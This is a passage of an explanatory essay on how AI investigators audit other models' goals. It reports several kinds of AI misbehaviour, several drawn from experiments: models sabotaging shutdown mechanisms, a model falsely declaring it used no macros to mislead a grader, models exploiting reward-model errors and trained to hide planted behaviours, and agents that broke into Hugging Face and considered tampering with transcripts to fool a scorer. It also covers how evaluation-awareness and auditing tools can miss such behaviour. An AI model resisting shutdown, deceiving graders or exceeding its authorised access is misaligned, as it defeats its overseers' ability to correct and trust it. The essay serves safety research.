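| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ten decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| *A simple program that assumes the rule is a decision tree* | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking a model for its reasons is the best method if it explains itself truthfully. If its explanation is false, its stated reasons do slightly more harm than good, and there is a case for looking inside the model. Relevance patching, which traces how much each piece of information contributed to the answer, then helps by about four points. Sparse autoencoders and several other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these tools mostly identified which pieces of information were present (a response claim), whereas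 relevance patching identified which ones affected the decision (an effect claim).

The last row of the table shows a simple program that had no access to the models' internals. It was given the same ten decisions as the investigators, but also the kind of rule to look for. It took a vote among the decision trees that fitted those decisions. At worst it scored three or four points below relevance patching, the best white-box tool, and it almost matched it on the models that state a false rule. Knowing the form of the answer therefore helped nearly as much as the best white-box tool, but someone investigating a real model's goals doesn't know what form the answer takes.

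Even this test is a limited measure of AI investigators, because the AI that wrote down the rule couldn't choose its own experiments and had to work with ten decisions picked at random. When a rule used four pieces of information, every method got only about 57 to 61 per cent of predictions right, not much better than tossing a coin.

### Behaviours, descriptions and goals

In most of these tests, the correct answer is a behaviour. AuditBench describes one of its planted behaviours as the model secretly wanting users to become attached to it and steering conversations towards emotional connection. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that the models' replies showed the behaviour, but didn't separately check whether the models had that goal. An investigator that noticed the steering would probably pass, even if it also gave a mistaken account of why the model does it.

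Pando has a still clearer example, in which the model answers yes or no to a question about a policy violation. Zhong and colleagues give a sample rule under which the answer is yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is high. A random procedure chose the rule, but a reader who saw those decisions might well conclude that the model misbehaves when it thinks nobody is watching. An investigator could predict the decisions perfectly and still wrongly attribute a motive to the model, and that error would not change the score.

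Scoring by description can also give credit to an answer that omits an important detail. Suppose the answer key for the coding assistant says "seeks wider permissions by winning approval", and an investigator reports that "it writes code to please reviewers". A judge could reasonably count this as a match, since it captures most of what the assistant does, but the company wanted to know about the permissions. AuditBench instructs its judge to reject vague answers, which helps, but nobody can specify in advance which missing detail will matter.

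In AuditBench, the investigator is also told that the model has a planted behaviour, and it gets ten guesses. Those conditions are reasonable for comparing tools, but a company investigating its own assistant doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and it can't act on ten suspicions when at least nine may be wrong. It also needs to know how often the investigator flags a harmless model. Suppose an investigator flags 90 per cent of assistants that seek permissions and 10 per cent of those that don't. If one assistant in 20 seeks permissions, only about a third of the flags will be correct.

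In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an audit on three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither benign model. This is encouraging, but two benign models are far too few to estimate a rate of false accusations. The saboteurs also weren't trained to hide what they did. Because a person took part in the audit, the result doesn't show what the agent would have concluded by itself.

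Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model may also introduce others without knowing it. When Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI scan their investigators' transcripts for unintended behaviour, it found that some models finished their own reply and then wrote the user's next message. A follow-up check found this in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models with the stricter training against confessing. The cause was a mistake in the training data, so they corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments. Before the fix, an investigator that correctly reported this fault would have been marked wrong under the answer key.

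### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

An AI investigator's score on planted behaviours is a reliable guide only if those behaviours are like the ones that arise in ordinary training. Similarly, a hospital can trust its blood-testing machine only if the technicians' test samples are like patients' samples.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, reports that training a model on a narrow topic alters a small and interpretable part of its internal activity. As Sheshadri and colleagues describe it, an AI agent that compared the model's activity from before and after this training could infer the topic significantly more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. Minder's team could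 also recover some of the content of the training documents with simple techniques. An AI that does well on planted behaviours may therefore be good at spotting recent, narrow training. Ordinary training changes many things at once, so the trace of any one goal could be much harder to pick out.

Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than ones that arise unintentionally. The AuditBench team and Marks and colleagues both trained their models to hide the planted behaviours, which Marks and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. A coding assistant that had learned to seek approval without anyone intending it might say so if asked.

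In AuditBench, how often investigators found a behaviour depended on how it had been planted. Averaged over all the tools, they found the same 14 behaviours in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest kind of model (trained on documents, with the milder training against confessing) and in 22.2 per cent on the hardest (trained on demonstrations, with the stricter training). Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind is most like the advanced models that people will want to audit. The company therefore couldn't treat an investigator's AuditBench score as the probability that the investigator is right about the coding assistant, even if the question were only about behaviour.

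### What the scores are good for

A defender of these tests can argue, largely correctly, that they are meant to rank tools and expose weak investigators, not to certify claims about goals, and that the planted behaviours therefore need only be a reasonable challenge. Without AuditBench, few people would have guessed that a tool for making models more honest would cut an investigator's success rate by a third, or that an investigator would ignore a useful tool in most runs where it was available. Anthropic learned from its own game that its agents fixate on early ideas, and it could measure how much pooling helped.

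A score also gives an AI something to improve. Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent spend about 25 hours testing 78 versions of the AI that works out the rules. People encouraged the agent and kept it running but gave no advice about methods. The best version beat relevance patching by one or two points on most of the tests, a margin that could be due to chance. Its advantage was clearer in identifying the pieces of information that a rule uses. The gains were modest, but nobody had to judge the agent's ideas one by one.

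The tool rankings don't always carry over from one test to another. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to solving Marks and colleagues' game, whereas black-box tools did best on AuditBench. On the hardest AuditBench models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two points.

Low scores are usually easier to interpret than high ones. If an investigator often misses a planted behaviour, even when it knows there is one and has ten guesses, then its report that it found nothing wrong with another model is not reassuring. A high score could come from skill at inferring models' goals, from skill at finding traces of narrow training, or from having read about the answer.

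The company could run its own game by training one copy of the coding assistant to seek approval, another to write correct code and a third to seek permissions, and giving a fourth some ordinary extra training. It would then have to check that the first three had learned their goals by testing them in situations where those goals lead to different behavior, such as the test with the automatic grant of permissions. If an AI investigator mistook the copy trained to seek permissions for the one trained to write correct code, the company would learn at little risk not to rely on that investigator.

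If the investigator repeatedly identified all four copies correctly, the company would know that the investigator can tell these goals apart when somebody has deliberately planted them in this assistant. That would be a good reason to prefer it to an investigator that had failed. But the original assistant acquired whatever goal it has during long training in which correct code, approval and permissions nearly always came together. Its goal may be a mixture of the three or something nobody thought to plant, and the four copies would not have tested whether the investigator could identify such a goal.

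## Attributing motives to models with no planted goal

The company is asking about the original coding assistant, for which nobody knows the correct answer. Developers and outside researchers have been in the same position several times since 2025. Each time, a model did something worrying, nobody knew why, and they had to infer its motives from whatever they could observe. An older episode in ape research shows how easily that can go wrong.

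### The lesson of the signing apes

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which seemed to be a phrase she had invented. Other researchers reported similar feats. The excitement lasted until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it, and that Nim's famous 16-sign sentence just repeated the same few pleas for an orange. The records fitted a more mundane explanation, that the animals signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted. Nobody had tested this explanation before because nobody had specified what would count as language.

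Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, retell this story because they see the same faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want. Much of the evidence is anecdotal. In one well-known case, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and posed as a blind person. Accounts often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Many studies also lack a control condition, or use words such as "pretending" that their experiments don't support. Summerfield and colleagues point out that an actor can play a gangster convincingly without the performance showing what the actor wants or how he behaves offstage.

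The critique doesn't rule out scheming by models. Its demand for control conditions is its most useful part, because researchers can act on it. The comparison with actors is less decisive, because a coding assistant that played a character who seeks permissions whenever it was at work would be as dangerous to a company as one that really sought them.

### Models that resisted shutdown

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, gave models simple maths problems and, partway through, told them that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The researchers, from the safety organisation Palisade Research, then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every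 time.

The models might have been trying to survive, or they might have been trying to finish the problems, as the prompt also told them to, and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. To separate these explanations, Schlatter and colleagues told the models to allow the shutdown even if they hadn't finished. Resistance fell, but one model, codex-mini, still prevented the shutdown in 47 per cent of tests. In another version, the researchers warned each model that the computer held its only copy and that, if shut down, it would "never run again". Every model they tested then resisted substantially more. The researchers took this as a sign of survival-oriented behaviour in some circumstances, but thought the models had probably recognised the scenario as fictional. Press coverage of Palisade's work was less guarded. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* opens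 with the claim that chatbots may be developing a "survival drive".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports a second investigation, in which the company's interpretability team rebuilt the environment. They studied what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and did rather than its internal activity. Asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown, so they counted the model as compliant only if it asked immediately. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after being warned about the shutdown, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The team then varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

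| Version of the task | Runs in which Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Unclarified instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

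The priority instruction also stopped all resistance in o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does, but did not rule one out. Summerfield and colleagues had made a similar point about shutdown studies in general. A model told to recommend one dessert, but informed that another is better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that dangerous. The last row of the table is the kind of control they ask for, since it removes the conflict but keeps the shutdown.

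These results are strong evidence against a drive powerful enough to override clear instructions, but weaker evidence against a mild preference for survival. The warning about a newer model was added to an instruction that had already eliminated Gemini's resistance, so a mild preference could have gone undetected. Adding the warning to the version with 84 per cent compliance would make such a preference easier to detect. Palisade's "never run again" test was closer to that, and resistance did increase. The priority instruction also told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem, so some of the improvement may have come from explaining what compliance involved.

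A third reading is that Gemini interpreted the shutdown as part of a puzzle, and so may not have thought anything was at stake. In the version with 84 per cent compliance, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 89 per cent of its non-compliant runs.

A reader who commented on the Palisade post suspected that these models behave as if they were still in training, where finishing the task earns a reward. To test this, the reader rewrote the prompt as a scoring scheme that gave points for allowing the shutdown. Shutdown avoidance fell to zero in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini, and to one in 100 for codex-mini. When a line like "never run again" was added, no model avoided shutdown more than twice in 100 runs. These results support the task-completion reading, though again the instruction was clear enough to hide a mild preference.

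Some of the disagreement was about whether the rival explanations were distinct. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that wanting to finish the task isn't an alternative to the worrying explanation. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it has stopped, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. On this view, Gemini may have followed exactly that reasoning and cared more about explicit instructions. One of the investigators replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task differs from a general tendency, learned in training, to preserve oneself whenever possible. The narrower explanation was enough to account for the results.

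Both sides accepted the same data. The distinction would matter to the company, because it could safely switch off an assistant between jobs if the assistant had only the narrower motive. But the commenter expected the narrower reasoning to spread to more situations as models become more capable, which these experiments did not test.

Later results make it harder to explain every model's behaviour by ambiguity alone. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) report in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Even an explicit instruction may leave unclear which of two instructions takes priority. The models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Neither a survival drive nor a wish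 to finish the task would obviously produce this difference.

### Turning internal activity into text

Evidence from inside a model might have helped to separate these readings. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the model's activity h at a single token and writes a short explanation z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activity. Training reduces the average of

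‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The verbaliser earns more reward when its text leads to a better reconstruction.

A high score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, then trained both copies on these summaries so that the text would start out readable. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activity.

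In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an explanation of its internal activity included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If Opus behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in real use. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations showed signs of such suspicion in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding, where Opus never voiced it, and on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations.

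Opus may have suspected a test, or the suspicion may exist only in the verbaliser's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe Opus's beliefs, so they changed things that ought to affect them. They compared tests with real use, and they strengthened or weakened a pattern of activity associated with testing. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measured suspicion rose and fell with the pattern. It was never higher on the realistic prompts than on the originals, although several of those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

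These results would be hard to explain if the verbaliser were simply making things up. They are weaker evidence that the model suspects a test, rather than just recognising text that looks like one. Summerfield and colleagues draw this distinction in criticising a study of whether models could pick out transcripts of evaluations. They say that a network that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't thereby know whether its own computer is indoors. Some of the explanations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted as awareness mention only that the text fits the format of a particular benchmark. They also strengthened the pattern associated with testing in every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so that experiment mainly shows that the verbaliser reports such activity when it is there.

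The percentages also depend on the counting rule. A transcript counted as showing awareness if the explanation for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to testing. If the tokens were independent, one such explanation in about 290 would produce a rate of 16 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparisons. In the blackmail test, the measure showed less awareness than Opus expressed in its own writing.

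Even if Opus suspected a test, it may have had other reasons for not blackmailing the engineer. To show that the suspicion was the reason, someone would have to remove it and see whether Opus then blackmailed the engineer more often.

### When plausible text is wrong

The explanations sometimes contain obvious falsehoods. For a prompt about someone grabbing a carrot, the verbaliser quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser is usually more accurate about themes than about details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But they could establish this only for claims about the prompt, which they could check against its text. Claims about what the model intends can't be checked that way.

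The verbaliser is also a language model and may infer more than the activity contains. It starts out by imitating another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking, so a motive it reports may reflect what it learned from those guesses rather than the activity itself.

In the Opus 4.6 audit, the researchers had to decide how seriously to take a mention of deception. They gave Opus a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. Opus told the user 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which looks like concealment. The explanations mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't been planning to deceive anyone.

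They checked their account with attribution graphs, which estimate how much particular features contribute to an output. Features for the answer Opus had worked out before using the tool outweighed features for the tool's answer. This is good evidence about where 491 came from, but much weaker evidence about why Opus didn't mention 492, the omission that had looked deceptive. The inference from timing also assumes that the verbaliser would have detected any earlier plan.

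The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached the opposite conclusion in another case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the example from the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. The model had to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one and added a variable declaring that it had used none. The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead the task's grader, and the researchers take this as evidence of unspoken reasoning about a grader.

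That may well be right. A false declaration is suspicious in itself, but a model could also have produced one by carelessly filling in what the task seemed to require. The follow-up experiment doesn't settle whether Mythos Preview meant to deceive a grader, because it used a different model, Opus 4.6, and tested a different question. The system prompt revealed a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited an explanation so that "reward" became "penalty", used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in activity, and applied that change to the model. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, so it evidently used what it represented about the reward, at least in this setting. The researchers describe the setting as brittle and couldn't reproduce it through the public version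 of the model.

The verbaliser mentioned deception in both audits, and people discounted it in one and accepted it in the other. Their reasons were sensible but came from reading the explanations in context and weren't part of the method.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data. They found confirmation outside the model, in training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. This let them explain the behaviour without attributing any motive to the model.

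### An AI investigator with the same tool

Anthropic also gave the tool to an AI investigator, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to examine Marks and colleagues' model, which exploits errors in reward models. To succeed, the investigator had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 per cent with other tools.

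This is progress on the earlier games, in which investigators relied on finding the incriminating documents. In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found an explanation that described this as a known reward-model bias. But the investigator still failed in about six runs out of seven. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the planted knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that training the autoencoder brought this knowledge out. That makes it hard to tell whether an explanation describes the model's activity at that moment or something the verbaliser had learned.

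The choice of layer mattered too. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the reward-model errors behind them. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

### What the agents in the July incident were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. The obvious alternative explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

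The order of events counts against this rival explanation. To complete a task, an agent had to submit a secret string called a flag. Hours after they started sharing messages, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They kept going because they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended, so they had little reason to look for a proper solution to steal.

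The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. Many agents considered tampering with their own transcripts, and in every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Written reasoning can misrepresent a model's motives, but here it fits what the agents did. This is much stronger evidence than an anecdote, because the two readings predict different behaviour once the agents had the flags.

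The investigators had no access to the main model in the incident, so they couldn't run the obvious control of telling fresh copies that nobody would read the transcripts and checking whether the copies still focused on the scorer. They also report no evidence from the model's internal activity.

Learning about the scorer was also only a means to an end. Each agent may have wanted a passing score for itself. Yet some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances and help the others, which looks more like concern for the group. Their recruiters often picked agents with little budget left, and one told an agent that its score was already lost. OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. The investigators' agreed scope didn't cover whether they did, how the behaviour arose in training,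 or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A claim about the agents' goals would have to address that last question.

*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what a stronger claim about the incident would require. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on. A natural explanation is that they knew it was wrong but wanted to succeed more. If they had stopped, an equally natural explanation would have been that they understood the limit and respected it. To show that an agent represented the conflict and resolved it in favour of the task, someone would need to decode the limit from the agent's activity and check that editing that representation changes whether the agent stops.

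### Which judgements an AI made

AI systems did a good deal of the interpretive work in all these investigations.

| Investigation | What an AI did | How people checked it | Who drew the conclusion about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown resistance (Google DeepMind) | Sorted Gemini's reasoning by whether it suspected a puzzle | Reviewed a sample | People |
| Unspoken suspicion of a test | Wrote the explanations and labelled those that referred to testing | Labelled 186 themselves and agreed with the AI on 97 per cent | People |
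| Marks and colleagues' model | Investigated the model and named the cause of its behaviour; another AI graded the reports | Graded 22 reports themselves while adjusting the grading rules | The AI |
| The July incident | Searched and summarised the transcripts and messages | Spot-checked what they could | People, relying heavily on the AI's summaries |

Labelling seems the easiest part to delegate, because people can label a sample themselves and compare. The 97 per cent agreement shows that the AI applied the researchers' definition of awareness much as they did, but not that naming a benchmark should count as awareness. People also decided what counted as resisting shutdown, and this visibly affected the results. When instructed to allow shutdown, Gemini complied in every Palisade test, where only successful sabotage counted as resistance. With a similar instruction, it complied in 84 per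 cent of Google DeepMind's runs, where even looking at the files counted.

An AI officially named the cause of a model's behaviour only in the game with the planted answer. The division of labour between humans and AI is less clear for the July incident. Wijk and colleagues used agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had to defer to them to a substantial extent. The agents made errors that took some time to catch, and often uncritically adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it was misleading them. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but they had six days, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of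 tokens.

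## Checking an AI's goal claim without repeating its work

The investigators of the July incident could only spot-check their AI agents' analysis. A company that asks an AI about its coding assistant's goals will be in much the same position. Suppose an investigator agent runs 2,000 experiments and reports that the assistant wants approval and has no separate interest in permissions. A checker on the safety team has two days to decide whether to believe the report.

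Checking an AI's claim about a model's goals may be much easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but anyone can check them by multiplying. The argument against delegation depends on the assumption that goal claims are different because checking one takes the same judgement as making it. How far that is true depends on which check the reviewer uses.

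### Predicting what the model will do

A correct claim about why a model does something should help people predict what it will do when the circumstances change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, describes an automated system built around this idea, called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Another AI reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behaviour. For each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. An AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

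In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. This mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, and in one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters a and b. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also led to the mistake. The agent concluded that Gemma was relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

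Karvonen and colleagues find many of these explanations compelling but don't treat them as ground truth. An AI wrote them, and many are probably partly wrong or leave out an important cause. The measured effects of the edits are more trustworthy because they don't depend on anyone's theory of the behaviour. However, they still rely on another AI, which uses a fixed yes-or-no question to decide whether each response shows the behaviour.

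Researchers can use these measurements to score interpretability tools. Each test item claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits the agent thought worth trying. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original exchange and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activity. The tools are sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activity.

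None of the tools helped. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the predictor's score by −1.2 to +0.4 points out of 100, depending on the settings, and all of these differences could have been due to chance. Predictors from OpenAI and Google did no better with the tools, and neither did Opus after another Claude model spent a night trying to improve its prompts and settings.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the exchange. The output almost never linked the two as cause and effect. With natural language autoencoders, it did so for only 0.6 per cent of the claims whose edit had changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tool have helped on models with planted behaviours, where the planted behaviour often shows up as something the prompt doesn't explain. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually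 a feature of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in this way.

Hypotheses about a model's behaviour may be fairly easy to produce without the tools, and choosing between them may be the harder job. That would weaken the defence that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for people to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published successes of natural language autoencoders, including the model that answered English prompts in Russian. They gave two older Claude models a short description of each behaviour, with no tool output, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten.

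These results are limited because the behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, and the main results cover only those with a clear cause. The predictions also have no use in themselves, since anyone who can run the model can find out what an edit does by trying it. In their blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues say that the tools are most valuable where nobody can run such a test, and that failure on easy cases is not encouraging for hard ones. They discuss a recent system card's claim that a model had viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the bypass illegitimate, and the tool's output gives little evidence of that. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive.

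Prediction works well for checking claims about behaviour, which are easier to check than to make. The agent needed a series of experiments to discover that the names mattered, but a checker could confirm it by changing the names once and reading 30 responses.

A correct prediction supports a claim about a model's goal only if rival goals would have led to different behaviour. Suppose the agent says that the coding assistant wants approval, and predicts that the assistant will write fewer tests when it learns that nobody will review its code. The checker tries this and the assistant does write fewer tests, but that doesn't show which goal it has. An assistant that wants permissions would do the same, because it gets them only through review. So might one that wants correct code and assumes that unreviewed code is for temporary use.

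She therefore has to decide which rival goals to take seriously and write down what each one predicts before she runs the test. Letting the agent choose all the tests would also be unwise, since it could pick ones that its own account is bound to pass. Another AI, told to defend a rival goal, might choose better ones.

Asking the assistant itself is unlikely to settle the matter. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models became about as accurate as Opus, which made its predictions by reading the exchange. But a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so there was no sign that the models used private knowledge of themselves. The researchers also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. On new cases, these explanations helped weak AI readers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong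 ones, because the explanations contained confident details that were often wrong.

Some predictions are too dangerous to test. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher who works with the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct tests and safe ones. The company could give the assistant a mock production system, but the assistant may recognise that it isn't real. Giving it the real system would be a direct test, but the damage might be done by the time anyone saw the result.

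### Predicting the effect of an internal edit

The agent may also make claims about mechanisms, and these predict what happens when someone changes the model's activity. Karvonen and colleagues excluded such changes from their comparison because a predictor that could edit the model could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their negative result therefore doesn't apply to patching or steering.

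Checking an internal edit can take much less work than finding it. The agent may have tried thousands of edits before finding one that mattered, but the checker only has to run that one and, for comparison, some random edits of the same size.

In the earlier test, only the fix that the code reviewer will reject triggers an automatic grant of permissions. Suppose a second agent says that the assistant wants permissions, and claims to have found where the assistant represents the coming grant. The second agent should then predict that the assistant will write the rejected fix, and that weakening this representation will remove its preference for that fix. If both predictions come true and random edits don't remove the preference, it is hard to see how permissions could be irrelevant to the choice.

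That would establish a use claim for this test. The checker still has to judge whether the edit changed only the assistant's expectation of a grant. In the maze experiments, edits to the cheese channels redirected the network, but the channels may only have recorded where the cheese was. Karvonen and colleagues say it is often difficult to design an experiment that isolates the supposed cause. A strong enough edit may also disrupt the assistant. The agent should state in advance how strong the edit will be and which results would count against its claim. Otherwise it can keep adjusting the strength until the prediction comes true.

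### Agreement between investigators

The company could instead ask nine AI reviewers whether the assistant seeks permissions, and accept the majority's answer. Suppose each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least five of the nine are wrong is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0009

where k runs from 5 to 9 and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers from nine. The majority is wrong about 0.09 per cent of the time.

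Now suppose that all nine reviewers make the same mistake in 5 per cent of cases, perhaps because they misread the same feature, and that each errs independently in about 5.3 per cent of the remaining cases. This keeps each reviewer's overall error rate at 10 per cent.

| | Errors are independent | All nine share an error in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| A given reviewer is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| The majority is wrong | 0.09% | 5% |
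| A unanimous verdict is wrong | Less than one time in 100 million | 8% |

If reviewers tend to make the same errors, their unanimous verdict is hardly more reliable than a single reviewer's, and adding 90 more who make those errors wouldn't help.

Real models do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges choose the better of two responses. The judges were five small open models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.21. By a standard formula, n judges then provide as much independent evidence as

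n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated, which here comes to about 3.5. (This describes how far the average vote can be trusted statistically. It doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.)

The more accurate models shared more of their errors. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation in the example with nine reviewers is about 0.47, so the example isn't especially pessimistic.

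Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different providers as among three Google models. Strong and weak models shared few errors, but the majority vote of a mixed group of 11 was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone.

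A majority can also outvote the one model that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

In all of these studies, the researchers knew the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which errors the judges share before relying on their agreement. The company has no such examples for goals that arise in ordinary training. It could test its reviewers on models with planted goals, but reviewers that make different mistakes about planted goals may still make the same mistakes about natural ones.

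Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be a general problem for automated alignment research. They warn of errors that remain after training on human approval, and of mistakes unlike any a human colleague would make. In one of their examples, an agent puts "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

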